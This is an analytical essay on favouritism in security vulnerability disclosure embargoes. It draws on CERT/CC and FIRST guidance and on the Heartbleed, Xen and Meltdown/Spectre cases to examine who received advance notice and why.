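# Embargo favouritism in vulnerability disclosure: Meltdown, Spectre and the lessons for AI defender programmes

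## How disclosure embargoes work and when a head start is favouritism

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure means reporting a security flaw privately to those who can repair it, preparing a fix, and publishing the flaw and the fix on an agreed date. A vulnerability, or flaw, is a weakness in software or hardware that lets an attacker do something the owner did not allow. An exploit is working code, or a method, that uses the flaw. The embargo is the period before the agreed date, during which everyone who knows of the flaw keeps it secret. An organisation that learns of the flaw during the embargo has a head start, the time between its private notice and the public announcement.

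Organisations rarely get equal head starts, and much of the inequality exists because they have different work to do. It becomes embargo favouritism when some get a head start because of their size, commercial ties or personal contacts, while others that protect users in the same way and need the time just as much are left out. In 2018 the US Senate considered how companies choose whom to tell, after a few large companies had kept the processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre secret for about six months. Companies whose AI models find flaws now face the same choice.

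Disclosure mostly works when one researcher reports to one vendor. Art Manion, then technical manager for vulnerability analysis at the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Senate's commerce committee that this case was "largely a solved problem", but that disclosure among many vendors "remains unsolved" (*Written Testimony of Art Manion*, 2018).

### One flaw from report to repair

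A researcher testing a photo-printing product discovers that a malformed image file makes it run code hidden in the file. The researcher is the finder, and on day 0 sends a private report to the company that sells the product. By day 4 the company's engineers have traced the flaw to a library, a piece of shared code, that reads image files. Because they did not write the library, they pass the report to the upstream project, the group that maintains it. CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD*, a chapter of its online guide, describes this route, in which a flaw first turns up in one product and the library's developer then has to write the fix for everybody.

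The upstream project knows that hundreds of products include its code, but it could name perhaps thirty of them. On day 7 it asks a coordinator for help. Coordinators, such as CERT/CC, are neutral bodies that help finders and vendors reach each other and agree on dates. CERT/CC generally aims to publish 45 days after it first tries to contact a vendor, with some room to negotiate, and the parties here agree on day 45. From 2020 CERT/CC also hosted VINCE, the platform used for many of these cases. On 17 September 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) replaced VINCE with a system that it hosts and manages itself, as French reported in *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2026). Manion had told the Senate that government involvement in disclosure might make vendors less willing to take part.

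On day 24 the upstream project has a fix that changes twelve lines. On day 31 it sends the fix privately to distributors such as Debian and Red Hat, which package upstream code for users. A distributor typically supports several older versions of the library, so it has to adapt the fix to each of them, rebuild the packages and check that other programs still work. In this example that takes two weeks. On day 45 the project, the photo company and the distributors all publish.

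Most operators, the organisations that run the affected systems, hear of the flaw only then. A bank installs the fix that night, but a hospital first tests every change on spare machines and installs the fix on day 80. Such delays are common. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) lists the usual causes in its *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020): users fear that an update will break something, testing takes time and staff, automatic updates are missing or switched off, and some systems are too old for the vendor to support. FIRST defines exposure as the time from the discovery of a flaw until no one can exploit it. The hospital is exposed for at least 80 days, and for the last 35 any attacker could read about the flaw.

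### Why the parties keep it secret, and why some need notice first

A published fix can help attackers exploit the flaw it repairs, because they can compare the old code with the new and work out what the changes prevent. FIRST warns that one vendor's fix can also reveal the same flaw in another vendor's product.

So the upstream project would do harm if it published on day 24, as soon as its fix was ready. People who take the library straight from the project could repair their systems at once, but everyone who relies on a distributor would have nothing to install until about day 38, with details of the flaw already public. The embargo exists to close that gap, but it does so only for the distributors it includes. A distributor that first hears of the flaw when the embargo ends on day 45 needs two weeks to prepare its fix and finishes on day 59. During those two weeks, its users are exposed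 to a public flaw and can do little except switch off the affected systems. They bear most of the harm from their distributor's exclusion, though they had no part in that decision.

Long supply chains make this worse. CERT/CC gives the example of a library inside the Android operating system. The library's developer fixes it, Google adds the fix to Android, the phone maker updates its own version, the carrier tests that version, and then the phone's owner gets the update. Each step lowers the chance that the fix arrives in good time, or at all.

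Secrecy also puts users at risk, because during the embargo they cannot protect themselves against someone who already knows of the flaw. The few finders who publish everything immediately give this as their reason. In a survey of about 400 researchers cited by FIRST, 92% followed some form of coordinated disclosure and 4% went straight to the public. Sometimes another person independently finds the same flaw during the embargo, although CERT/CC describes documented instances as relatively rare. Leaks also happen, and they become more likely as more parties join and the embargo goes on longer.

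Even vendors inside the embargo can have conflicting interests. If vendor A is ready on day 30 but vendor B needs until day 45, waiting for B leaves A's customers vulnerable for another 15 days, while publishing on day 30 exposes B's customers before B has a fix. CERT/CC's *Response Pacing and Synchronization* describes this dilemma and concludes that it has no single right answer.

### Four reasons for unequal notice

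Staged notice by role is the least controversial. Manion described three rounds. The first goes to the originating vendors, who made the flawed component and can change it. The second goes to downstream vendors, who build that component into their own products. A third round, which he called rare, can include the companies that keep the internet running while patches go out, major service providers, and other critical infrastructure when the flaw affects it acutely. CERT/CC's *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy* says operators belong in the early rounds when they can apply a mitigation, a measure that makes the flaw harder to exploit, before a fix exists. By this logic the hospital was not slighted, because it had no fix to install until its distributor had finished. It might have used a few days' warning to arrange staff and spare machines, but it did not need the twelve lines of code.

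A coordinator may also leave a vendor out because it expects a leak or an early release. Some vendors have a policy of publishing fixes as soon as they are ready, and one such vendor can end the embargo for everybody. Manion said that coordinators sometimes withhold notice from a vendor whose policy is incompatible with the embargo, or that they cannot trust to cooperate. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* gives three ways to handle a vendor that will not wait: shorten the embargo for all, tell the fast vendor late enough that it is ready on the same day as the rest, or leave it out and let it catch up afterwards. The guide rates leaving it out as nearly always the worst option. Excluding a vendor over the risk of leaks can still be fair, but the decision should be based on something the vendor has done or announced, and even then late notice is usually better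 than none.

Very often, vendors are left out of an embargo by oversight. The upstream project did not know that a distributor used its code, or had no secure way to reach it. CERT/CC notified 1,643 vendors of a flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging library, and is fairly sure that it still missed more than a few. FIRST gives an older example called httpoxy, a flaw in the way web servers hand requests to other programs. Someone noticed it in 2001 and others rediscovered it many times, but no one checked widely for it in competing products until 2016, when an exploit appeared. The remedy for oversight is a better contact list. Sometimes it is publication itself, which reveals unknown downstream vendors so that the next finder can reach them.

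That leaves commercial and personal ties. FIRST lists a vendor withholding information "for perceived competitive advantage" as one possible cause of missing communication between vendors. Few vendors would admit to this. A milder form of favouritism is probably more common, and it results from good advice. FIRST tells vendors to build relationships and communication channels before a crisis and to join trusted networks such as vetted mailing lists. Vendors that do so respond faster. But keeping up these contacts takes staff time for mailing lists and conferences, so a three-person distributor may not have them, even if it has just as many users at risk as a larger organisation.

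These reasons are easy to confuse because in each case the excluded organisation hears nothing until the public announcement. Oversight and personal ties are especially hard to tell apart in a single case, though the difference tends to show afterwards. An upstream project that forgot a distributor can add it to the list once the distributor complains. If the project refuses, it needs a reason, and a general remark about leaks is a weak one unless the project applies the same standard to those already on the list.

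### Choosing whom to tell

Both sets of guidelines lean towards telling more people and keeping embargoes shorter. CERT/CC advises telling every affected vendor as much as possible, as early as possible, and shortening the embargo as the number of parties rises. FIRST recommends a reasonable embargo unless the flaw is already public or being exploited. It also recommends publishing policies with timelines and using a coordinator when many vendors are involved. Government agencies have since moved in the same direction on timing. In July 2026 CISA, the US National Security Agency and their Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts wrote that "long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk" (quoted in TechInformed's *Cyber agencies push disclosure beyond the reporting inbox*), but they set no single deadline.

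FIRST also describes a kind of advance notice that favours nobody. On 28 April 2016 the project behind OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic, announced that fixes for several serious flaws would come out on 3 May. It gave no details that would help an attacker. Everyone had the same five days to find out which of their systems used OpenSSL and to have people ready. This works well for operators but does much less for distributors, who need the code itself.

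A project may keep a pre-disclosure list, a standing list of organisations that receive notice of flaws before the public. The open-source search project OpenSearch created one in 2022 and called it "a risk balancing act" in *Documenting our security issue response process* (2022). A list that is too broad risks a leak, but without a list everyone has to rush to apply fixes on the day of disclosure.

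The guidelines give no rule for choosing between two similar organisations. CERT/CC asks by what criteria one should notify service provider X and not service provider Y, but answers only that once enough people know, a leak becomes certain and one might as well go public.

One working test for favouritism is whether the people who chose who got a head start would also have told a comparable organisation with the same protective role, need for preparation time and record of keeping secrets. If they would have, their list follows some principle, though not necessarily a good one. If they would not have, and only size, a contract or a personal connection separates the two organisations, the head start is favouritism.

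In a hypothetical case, two cloud hosts, companies that rent out computing power, use the same model of processor. One has a million servers and the other has 400. A flaw in the processor lets one customer's program read another customer's data, and the chip maker tells only the large host. Both hosts have the same protective role, since each must protect customers who share its machines from one another. Manion said Meltdown and Spectre posed the greatest risk in shared hosting of this kind. Both hosts also have to install updates, restart every server and warn their customers, and neither has ever leaked a secret, so the chip maker fails the test by telling only the large one.

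The large host's head start is partly defensible. The large host may write its own virtualisation software, the layer that keeps customers apart, and so may have its own fix to develop, whereas the small host gets that layer from a supplier. This difference in role justifies a head start for the weeks of writing and testing code. It does not justify one for the restarts, because once the fixes exist both hosts have the same job left to do.

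A harder argument to answer is that telling large hosts first protects more customers with less risk of a leak. One call to the large host protects the customers on a million servers, while reaching as many servers through hosts with 400 each would take 2,500 calls, any of which could lead to a leak. This is a good reason to keep the early circle small, but not to leave small hosts out entirely, because their customers face the same attack. The chip maker could tell small hosts two days before publication, when a leak would end the secrecy two days early instead of several months early.

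Finally, the chip maker might say that it doesn't know whether the small host can keep a secret. That may well be true, because nobody has ever trusted the small host with one. But if the chip maker treats having no record like having a bad one, no newcomer can ever qualify. It can instead ask the small host to sign whatever terms the large host signed before its first embargo, when the large host had no record either.

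## Heartbleed and Xen: two early rules on who gets advance notice

OpenSSL and Xen, two open-source projects, each wrote detailed public rules on advance notice after an embargo had gone badly. OpenSSL chose a short list, mainly of companies and projects that make operating systems. Xen, whose software divides one server among many customers, opened its list to almost any company that rents out space on such servers.

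### Heartbleed: who knew before 7 April 2014

Heartbleed was a flaw in an OpenSSL feature that checks whether an encrypted connection is still alive. One computer sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the same message back. Vulnerable versions of OpenSSL did not check the stated length against the actual message. An attacker could send a single byte, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and get back whatever lay next to that byte in the server's memory, which could include passwords or the private key that protects the site's traffic. OpenSSL had shipped the faulty code since March 2012. In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimated that 24–55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable at first.

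OpenSSL made the flaw public on 7 April 2014. Most of the dates in this table come from Durumeric and colleagues.

| Party | Knew by | Days before publication | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 21 March | 17 | Found the flaw and fixed its own servers |
| Cloudflare | 31 March | 7 | Fixed its servers after a private tip |
| OpenSSL | 1 April | 6 | Heard from Google |
| Codenomicon, a Finnish security firm | 2 April | 5 | Found the flaw independently |
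| NCSC-FI, Finland's national cyber security centre | 3 April | 4 | Heard from Codenomicon |
| Akamai | 4 April | 3 | Fixed its servers after a private tip |
| Red Hat | 6 April, US time | Less than 1 | Heard from OpenSSL |
| Facebook | Not disclosed | Unknown | Added protections before publication |

Google's head start may have been longer. Its fix is dated 21 March, but the company would not say when it found the flaw. Its sources told the Illawarra Mercury, an Australian newspaper, only that the discovery came no earlier than 1 March.

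Nobody has fully explained how Cloudflare, Akamai and Facebook learned of the flaw early. Cloudflare and Akamai run networks that carry traffic for other companies' websites. Mark Cox of OpenSSL told the newspaper that when Google reported the flaw to OpenSSL, it said it had already told "some infrastructure providers under embargo" but did not name them. Cloudflare's chief executive told eWeek that researchers involved in the discovery had contacted the company. On a public mailing list, Seifried (2014), a member of Red Hat's security team, attributed the tip to Codenomicon or NCSC-FI. But Cloudflare fixed its servers two days before Codenomicon found the flaw, and Danen (2014), also of Red Hat, wrote that OpenSSL had not told Cloudflare. If the dates are right, the tip most likely came from Google or someone Google had told. Someone in the wider OpenSSL community told Akamai. Facebook would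 not say who told it.

Distributors fared worse. Cox worked for Red Hat as well as OpenSSL, but according to Seifried he kept the two jobs apart and gave his employer no early warning. OpenSSL and Red Hat planned to tell other distributors on 7 April and publish on 9 April. Early on the 7th, Red Hat emailed a private list of distributors without giving details, but offered them to anyone who asked. That afternoon NCSC-FI passed Codenomicon's report to OpenSSL. Because two groups had now found the same flaw within weeks, attackers might have found it too, so OpenSSL published that day, about eleven hours after Red Hat's email.

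SUSE, Debian, FreeBSD and ALT Linux therefore had a few hours' notice at most. Ubuntu, Gentoo, Cisco and Juniper had none. The Illawarra Mercury reported that Amazon Web Services, Yahoo, Twitter, GoDaddy and CERT Australia had none either. The White House said the US government also learned of the flaw only when a private-sector report made it public. Christopher Soghoian of the American Civil Liberties Union told Nextgov that the government had itself to blame, because after the revelations about National Security Agency surveillance, companies could not be sure that an agency they warned would keep the information from another that would use it for spying.

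### What the private tips cost

Durumeric and colleagues found no attacks before publication in traffic recorded at four sites. On that evidence, keeping the bug secret probably did little harm. Potential attackers began scanning for vulnerable servers within 22 hours of publication. At about the same time, a researcher scanned the 10,000 most popular sites and found 630 vulnerable, including Yahoo, then the fourth most visited in the world. Some of Yahoo's services stayed vulnerable for up to 48 hours. Durumeric and colleagues concluded that the failure to notify several major operating system vendors had delayed recovery for users.

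Google's defenders argued that it had to protect its own users first and that eleven days was quick. Patrick Gray, an Australian security analyst, pointed out that the flaw had already been there for two years. These arguments are a fair defence of Google fixing its own servers, but they are less convincing as a defence of the tips. Amazon Web Services and the smaller cloud host DigitalOcean also had large numbers of customers to protect, and neither received a tip. DigitalOcean's John Edgar called the handling "absolutely atrocious" and felt sorry even for his competitors at Amazon.

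Amazon got no tip despite its size, so size does not explain who was told. People close to Silicon Valley's security teams told the Illawarra Mercury that engineers at Cloudflare and Facebook regularly talked to Google's, and that this was probably how the two companies heard. Gray thought this was how it should work. Groups with formal advance notice "always leak like sieves", he said, so a finder should tell only people it knows and trusts personally. His worry about leaks is reasonable, but under his rule a company whose engineers don't know the finder can do nothing to qualify. If Google did choose whom to tell through personal contacts, the tips were favouritism in the sense used in the first section.

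Cloudflare then used its head start as a selling point, though it later said it had not known it was among the few told early. On 7 April its engineer Nick Sullivan, in *Staying ahead of OpenSSL vulnerabilities*, called the episode a successful example of responsible disclosure. On 12 April the company told customers by email that they were safe because they had Cloudflare turned on, and that it had fixed the flaw "a week before it was publicly announced". *Message from CloudFare concerning Heartbleed* (Dissent, 2014) reproduces the email.

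### OpenSSL's rule and its commercial exception

That September, OpenSSL published its rules for handling flaws. Before a security release, it would publicly announce the date and the severity. For the most serious flaws, it would also privately send details and fixes a few days ahead to the makers of general-purpose operating systems that include OpenSSL, so they could prepare packages and report problems. Many sites run the copy of OpenSSL that came with their operating system, so they depend on the operating system's maker for the fix.

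Recipients also had obligations. Kirk reported OpenSSL's warning that it might stop notifying an organisation that leaked, or one that added no value over time through testing or corrections. OpenSSL also barred recipients from using advance notice in marketing. The Register's *OpenSSL promises devs advance notice of future bugs, slaps if they blab* (2014) quoted its example of an unacceptable pitch, which told people that as customers they "would have been protected a week ago". Cloudflare's email had come very close to making that pitch. IT World Canada quoted OpenSSL's rule on payment: "You can not pay us to get security patches in advance."

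Under these rules, Cloudflare no longer received advance notice. When OpenSSL fixed a batch of flaws in March 2015, Lackey (2015) told Cloudflare's customers in *OpenSSL Security Advisory of 19 March 2015* that only major operating system vendors had seen the details beforehand.

The ban on payment lasted less than four years. In February 2018 OpenSSL was looking for new sources of income, and one suggestion was to sell support contracts that included early fixes. OpenSSL explained in *Early access to security issues for support customers?* (2018) why it had kept the list short until then. Handling private notices could take several days of work before each release, because the fix and the advisory kept changing, sometimes in response to the recipients' own tests. Those tests had caught mistakes that would otherwise have forced several releases in quick succession. OpenSSL had also tried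 using outside coordinators, including CERT/CC, to notify more organisations, but found them too slow for the embargoes of only days that it wanted.

In May 2018 OpenSSL's management committee voted to remove the line about payment, but said it had no paid advance notice service and no plan for one. In 2020 its *Security Policy Update on prenotifications* allowed private notice to customers with a Premium Support contract, but not to those on cheaper contracts or to sponsors. The project argued that its staff already spent paid time working with these companies, and that a few of them could help test fixes without much extra work or risk of leaks. They would get notice on the same terms and at the same time as everyone else on the list, generally seven days or less before release.

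OpenSSL's current *Security Policy*, as it stood at the end of October 2026, is broader. Under it, the project usually sends private notice two weeks before a release, for Moderate flaws as well as High and Critical ones. Recipients include operating system makers and open-source projects derived from OpenSSL that have many users and offer the same in return. They may also include "organisations with which we have a commercial relationship". So a paying support customer may receive notice, but the policy does not promise it. The earlier bans on marketing and payment are no longer in the text.

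Everyone else gets only a public notice, usually a week before a release, like the one in April 2016. OpenSSL (2026) announced on 1 April that releases were due on 7 April.

OpenSSL has a practical case for its commercial exception, because customers that test fixes improve them for everyone. But two makers of network equipment might both build OpenSSL into their products and be able to test fixes equally well, while only one has a contract. The ordinary route onto the list is for operating systems, so the contract may be the only reason one maker gets advance notice and the other does not. The second maker's customers are then less protected for a reason unrelated to their need. The harm is limited because the advantage lasts about two weeks, and because OpenSSL said in 2020 that commercial agreements would not influence its decisions and that it would still release fixes as quickly as it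 could.

In 2018 OpenSSL doubted that anyone would want to buy early notice, since there had been only one High-severity flaw the previous year. Early notice is probably worth more now that it also covers Moderate-severity flaws.

### XSA-7 and the size of Xen's list

Xen is a hypervisor, which is software that runs virtual machines, known as guests. In early 2012 its pre-disclosure list was for distributors and large users. As a rule of thumb, "large" meant at least 300,000 guests, which excluded small hosting companies.

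That April a researcher reported a flaw that the project numbered XSA-7. Xen's security team sent a fix to the list on 17 April and planned to publish on 1 May. *Security vulnerability process, and CVE-2012-0217* (Jackson, 2012) contains the team's log of what happened next.

On 28 April one member of the list asked for more time. The team refused, because its policy did not provide for extending an embargo. The member then claimed support from other members, in some cases exaggerating it, and chief executives of several companies became involved. The member also pressured the employers of people in Xen's security team. When that failed, it went to the researcher's employer, about thirteen hours before the planned publication. The researcher then asked for a delay, and because the policy gave the finder control of the date, the team felt it had to agree. Publication slipped by six weeks,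 to 12 June. From 3 May people outside the list were asking about a flaw they had heard of, which the team took as a sign of leaks.

The delay did have some benefits. The researcher had already suggested an extension because the flaw affected a widely used proprietary operating system. In mid-May Xen discovered that its first fix was incomplete and sent out a simpler and sturdier one. But members who had been ready on 1 May had to hold back their fixes, and users remained exposed to a flaw that was no longer a well-kept secret.

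During the embargo, a public cloud provider asked to join the list, but the team believed the provider was too small to qualify. Afterwards Jackson asked the community about the size limit, and whether members should get advance notice only to prepare and test their fixes or operators could also install them early.

The case for a list of large hosts is much the same as in the first section's example of two cloud hosts. Lars Kurth, who spoke for the project in eWeek's *How Xen Manages Security Disclosure*, said the traditional wisdom was to keep such lists as small as possible. XSA-7 weakens the case for a list of large hosts, because news of the flaw had spread even from a list with a size limit.

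The case for small hosts also carries over from that example. It is stronger for hosts that build their service from Xen's source code, because no distributor prepares fixes for them. Admitting them was the obvious remedy. Jan Beulich, a developer who answered Jackson in a personal capacity, instead proposed letting members prepare fixes but not install them early. He wrote that anything more gave some downstream users an unfair advantage over others.

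Xen extended advance notice to small hosts under rules that took effect in May 2013. Xen Project's *Security disclosure process discussion update* had proposed replacing "large hosting providers" with "public hosting providers" and dropping the requirement that vendors and distributors be "widely deployed". Xen Project's *Security policy* now admits any host, vendor or distributor that offers the public a "genuine" service. For a paid service, "genuine" means that people are buying it. A free software project with two or three developers, each working three or four hours a week, would very likely qualify, but one person working a few hours a month probably would not.

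The 300,000-guest threshold still applies to organisations that run Xen only for themselves. A bank with 5,000 guests of its own cannot join the list, while a host with fifty paying customers can. One difference is that the bank's supplier may be on the list and able to prepare the bank's fix, but a bank that builds Xen from source has no supplier to do this.

Since 2015 applicants have had to write to a public mailing list and link to public evidence that they use Xen, offer a real service and accept reports of security problems. Jackson had argued that the security team should reject incomplete applications rather than look for the missing evidence itself. The team now may not accept an application without all the required information, and a rejected applicant can appeal. The published list has 75 entries, including Xen's own security team, Amazon, Alibaba, Oracle, and small hosts such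 as BitFolk and OnePoundWebHosting.

### XSA-108 and early installation

Whether members could install a fix before publication remained unsettled until the next big embargo. In autumn 2014 Amazon, Rackspace and IBM's SoftLayer restarted servers in their public clouds to fix another Xen flaw, XSA-108. Xen's policy forbade members to make patched software available, even to their own customers. In its review of the episode, *Security policy ambiguities*, the Xen Project's security team acknowledged that this rule could be read in two ways. A host that runs its customers' machines on a patched hypervisor does not give them the software, but it protects them with the fix before anyone else has it. Some members thought they had to wait and that those who went ahead had broken the embargo.

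Caution is reasonable because a patched system may behave slightly differently, and a customer who notices could work out the flaw. Outsiders can also infer from a mass restart that something serious is coming. But a host that must restart thousands of servers cannot finish on the day of publication, and its customers are exposed to a publicly known flaw until it does.

The project decided to allow early installation, with conditions. Since 2015 each advisory has stated whether members may install the fix during the embargo. The team normally allows it, even on servers whose customers don't know about the list. It restricts installation only when a visible change in behaviour would create a serious risk that someone rediscovers the flaw. Members may tell customers that a restart is for security and give the advisory's number and publication date, but they may not reveal anything about the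 flaw.

This makes membership worth much more, because a host on the list can protect its customers before the public learns of the flaw. If Xen had kept its size limit and allowed early installation, only customers of large hosts would have had that protection, and Beulich's objection would have been hard to answer.

Xen also had to deal with hosts that get the hypervisor from a software supplier. Such a host may be on the list and still have nothing to install, because its supplier's version is not ready or the supplier cannot share it. Xen Project (2014) proposed a private discussion list for members, so that both kinds of host could test a fix during the embargo. The discussion list has been in use since May 2015.

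Small hosts were slow to join the list. Xen added only one organisation between May 2013 and late September 2014, then 27 from 26 September to 1 October 2014, as the XSA-108 embargo was ending. The 27 included SoftLayer, Alibaba and many small hosts. News of the restarts probably prompted them to apply. For well over a year, most of these hosts had either not known about the rule or seen no reason to use it, and publishing fair criteria had done little for them. The rush also exposed a weakness in an open list, since anyone who notices signs of an embargo and runs a genuine small host can apply to receive the embargoed details. Xen asked its community how to handle applications made during an embargo, but its current policy sets no waiting period.

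### Short list or wide list

OpenSSL's short list limits leaks and saves its small team work. It helps people who get OpenSSL with their operating system, if the system's maker is on the list. It does much less for companies such as Cisco and Cloudflare, which build OpenSSL into their own products or services. Unless they get the details another way, they learn only the release date and severity in advance, and can't start work on the fix until attackers have the details too.

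Xen's wide list protects the customers of small hosts, but it requires trusting 74 outside organisations with every embargoed flaw. A longer list also includes more people who may want a different disclosure date. In 2012 one member used a gap in the rules to press the finder to change the date, and the project closed that gap in January 2026. Xen's security team, not the finder, now decides on any change of date after the list has been told of a flaw, so members have little reason to press the finder.

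Xen can open its list to every organisation that runs a public service on Xen because there are relatively few of them. OpenSSL is in so many products that a similar rule could admit thousands, and a leak would be almost certain. OpenSSL could still adopt Xen's public applications, published membership and right of appeal, since none of these requires a longer list. An excluded company could then check whether a competitor was admitted on merit or through a contract.

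OpenSSL's published policy also has no rule on whether recipients may install a fix early. This matters little for a distributor, which mainly prepares packages for others, but a paying customer that runs its own servers could install the fix early and gain the same advantage that Cloudflare had in 2014.

Neither project can control what a finder does before reporting a flaw. OpenSSL's policy includes a note that researchers and intermediaries may have their own rules on advance notice. Google told its chosen infrastructure providers about Heartbleed before it told OpenSSL, and a finder could do the same today.

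## Meltdown and Spectre: who was told, when, and by whom

In 2017 Google handled a bigger discovery than Heartbleed very differently. Its Project Zero team found flaws in the processors of almost every modern computer and reported them only to Intel, AMD and Arm, which design most of those processors. The team didn't tell the rest of Google, and it left the three companies to decide who else to tell.

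### How the flaws work

Processors are much faster than memory, so rather than always wait for data, a processor predicts what the program will do next and starts on it. This is called speculative execution. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but anything it fetched from memory stays for a while in the cache, a small store of recently used data. Reading from the cache is faster than reading from main memory, so a program can time its own reads to find out what the processor fetched.

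Suppose a computer stores the first character of a password as the number 83. The attacker's program creates a list of 256 entries, one for each value the character could have, and makes sure none of them is in the cache. It then gets the processor to read the character speculatively and fetch the list entry with that number. The processor soon finds that the program wasn't allowed to read the character and cancels the work, but entry 83 stays in the cache. When the program times a read of every entry, only entry 83 comes back quickly.

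Meltdown does this to the kernel, the core of the operating system, whose memory ordinary programs are not allowed to read. A Spectre attacker works less directly, making the processor guess wrongly so that another program briefly mishandles its own secrets and leaves traces of them in the cache. Microsoft's *Guidance to mitigate speculative execution side-channel vulnerabilities* lists two forms of Spectre, which affected Intel, AMD and Arm processors, and one form of Meltdown, which affected Intel and Arm. Arm said that most chips based on its designs had neither flaw.

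No single company could fix Meltdown and Spectre. Chipmakers could issue microcode, which changes how an existing processor carries out its instructions, but operating systems and virtualisation software also had to change. Linux, for example, needed page table isolation, which separates the kernel's memory from that of ordinary programs. Browsers needed fixes because a malicious web page can run code on a visitor's computer. Cloud hosts, where the risk was greatest, had to install the fixes and restart their servers. Manion told the Senate that even after these fixes, only newly designed processors would completely eliminate most of the flaws.

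### How word spread

Jann Horn of Project Zero discovered Spectre in May 2017 and emailed the three chipmakers on 1 June. On 22 June he found Meltdown and reported it to Intel. These dates come from a timeline in *Transient Execution Attacks*, a talk by Gruss (2018), whose team at Graz University of Technology in Austria later found Meltdown independently. In his email, which The Verge (2018) quoted, Horn asked each chipmaker to work out its own exposure and notify any other company that might be affected. He also warned them, "please don't share information unnecessarily."

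| Organisation | When it learned | From whom | Days before publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, AMD, Arm | 1 June 2017 | Project Zero | 216 |
| Arm's architecture partners | By 11 June | Arm | At least 206 |
| Microsoft | Unclear, probably by mid-July | Chipmakers | Unknown |
| Google's incident response team | Mid-July | Unclear | About 170 |
| Some Linux kernel developers | 25 October, as a rumour | Unclear | 70 |
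| A group of computer makers | 29 November | Intel | 35 |
| Red Hat | End of November | Unclear | About 35 |
| Several antivirus makers | "Several weeks" ahead | Microsoft | Unknown |
| The Graz team | 14 December, after finding Meltdown itself | Intel | 20 |
| BSD projects | Around Christmas | Unclear | About 11 |
| Amazon, Lenovo, Alibaba | Before 3 January | Intel, by press accounts | Unknown |
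| Apple, IBM, Huawei | Before 3 January | Unclear | Unknown |
| Arm's implementation partners | January 2018 | Arm | 2 at most |
| US-CERT and CERT/CC | 3 January 2018 | The public announcement | 0 |

In January 2018 the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to Intel, AMD, Arm, Google, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon about the embargo. The three chipmakers had known about the flaws since June 2017. Google's Project Zero had known since May, but the people who would have to protect Google's own products and cloud found out later. Softpedia wrongly reported that all seven companies had known since June, and that error is still easy to find.

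Those people heard 45 days late because of a misunderstanding. Project Zero is careful not to give Google early notice of other companies' flaws, since critics have accused it of doing so. Horn's email said that he had told nobody else at Google and that the chipmakers should tell whoever needed to know. Matt Linton of Google's incident response team said at the Black Hat security conference that the chipmakers notified companies such as Microsoft but missed that part of the email and assumed that Google already knew (TechTarget, *Meltdown and Spectre disclosure suffered "extraordinary miscommunication"*, 2018).

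Arm notified its customers in two rounds, following a clearer rule. It sells some customers a finished processor design. Others, its architecture partners, license only the underlying architecture and design their own processors, so Arm cannot tell whether those are vulnerable. Joyce Kim, Arm's chief marketing officer at the time, told the Senate that Arm alerted its architecture partners within ten days so that they could check (Kim, 2018, *Testimony of Joyce Kim*). Arm told customers with a finished design in January, when it could give them its own fix.

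This is the staged notice by role described in the first section, but Arm gave the second round very little notice. A phone chip maker with a ready-made fix still has to test it and pass it on to others. Arm seems to have accepted this, because when another Spectre variant emerged later in 2018, it told the affected customers about a month before publication.

Linux developers had a worse start. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the Linux kernel, said that some of them first heard rumours on 25 October, and only because another large operating system vendor had pressed Intel (Linux Today, *Linux Kernel Developer Criticizes Intel for Meltdown Spectre Response*). Red Hat, which sells one of the most widely used versions of Linux, got official word a month later. The BSD projects, which make a separate family of free operating systems, had about eleven days' notice, according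 to LWN, a Linux news site. A BSD representative told a 2018 panel that he did not attribute this to malice.

### One company set the date and three chose the names

The seven companies told the House that Project Zero set the length of the embargo after consulting the others, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers*. Project Zero normally gives a company 90 days before publishing, which would have set the deadline at 30 August. According to Global News's *Intel hid security flaws from U.S. officials until they were leaked*, AMD told the House that Google extended the deadline twice, first to 3 January and then to 9 January. The second date was the day of Microsoft's regular monthly security updates.

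Linton said the chipmakers "owned the embargo" and decided whom to tell, according to TechTarget's *Lessons learned from Meltdown and Spectre disclosure process* (2018). Intel first told a core group that developed fixes, and later told customers, including computer makers and cloud hosts. Arm told its licensees. AMD apparently told no one else, according to the summary of its reply in Tom's Hardware's *Intel, AMD, Google Respond To US Government Meltdown/Spectre Inquiry*.

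For the first five months, recipients could say very little to one another. Intel's customers had to sign confidentiality agreements that ran until 9 January, and Intel gave them only what they needed to install fixes. The chipmakers hardly talked among themselves either. Christopher Robinson of Red Hat told the Black Hat audience that chipmakers "don't like to share information". Eric Doerr of Microsoft compared the arrangement to a hub and spokes, in which each company dealt with a chipmaker rather than its peers.

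The arrangement slowed the repair work. Nobody was working on browsers until late October, when Microsoft told the other companies it had built an exploit that ran in one. The chipmakers, the researchers and a few affected vendors did not meet in person until early November, after their lawyers had agreed on terms to protect proprietary information. There, Google engineer Paul Turner explained Retpoline, a Spectre defence, to Google's competitors. Linton said that until then "we were all afraid to talk to one another", and Doerr said that collaboration improved by an order of magnitude afterwards.

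Even the researchers who found the flaws worked separately. On 27 October Intel asked the Graz team to approve the use of a Linux patch the team had written earlier that year, apparently without explaining why the patch had become urgent. Five weeks later the team found Meltdown independently and sent Intel the code. Intel called back on 14 December, said it already knew, and gave the team the publication date. The same day the Graz researchers spoke to Paul Kocher's group, which had found Spectre, and each group was surprised by what the other had found. They first spoke to Horn on 26 December.

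Probably nobody had a complete list of who knew. If the chipmakers had had one, they would probably have noticed that Google's response team was missing. Robinson said he had to be "very vocal" to get other commercial Linux companies included, and Linton also pushed for additions. Afterwards Linton recommended telling each participant who else had been informed, which suggests that nobody had done so. In mid-February the Senate Commerce Committee (2018) still found it "far from clear" who had known and when. It asked the companies, including Lenovo and Huawei, to name everyone they had told before publication.

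According to Linton, Google's own criteria covered people who maintain operating systems or virtualisation software, chip designers, and developers of certain low-level drivers. These criteria are sensible, and under the first, the BSD projects should have been told months earlier. But Google didn't control who was told, and the chipmakers who did had not agreed on a common standard.

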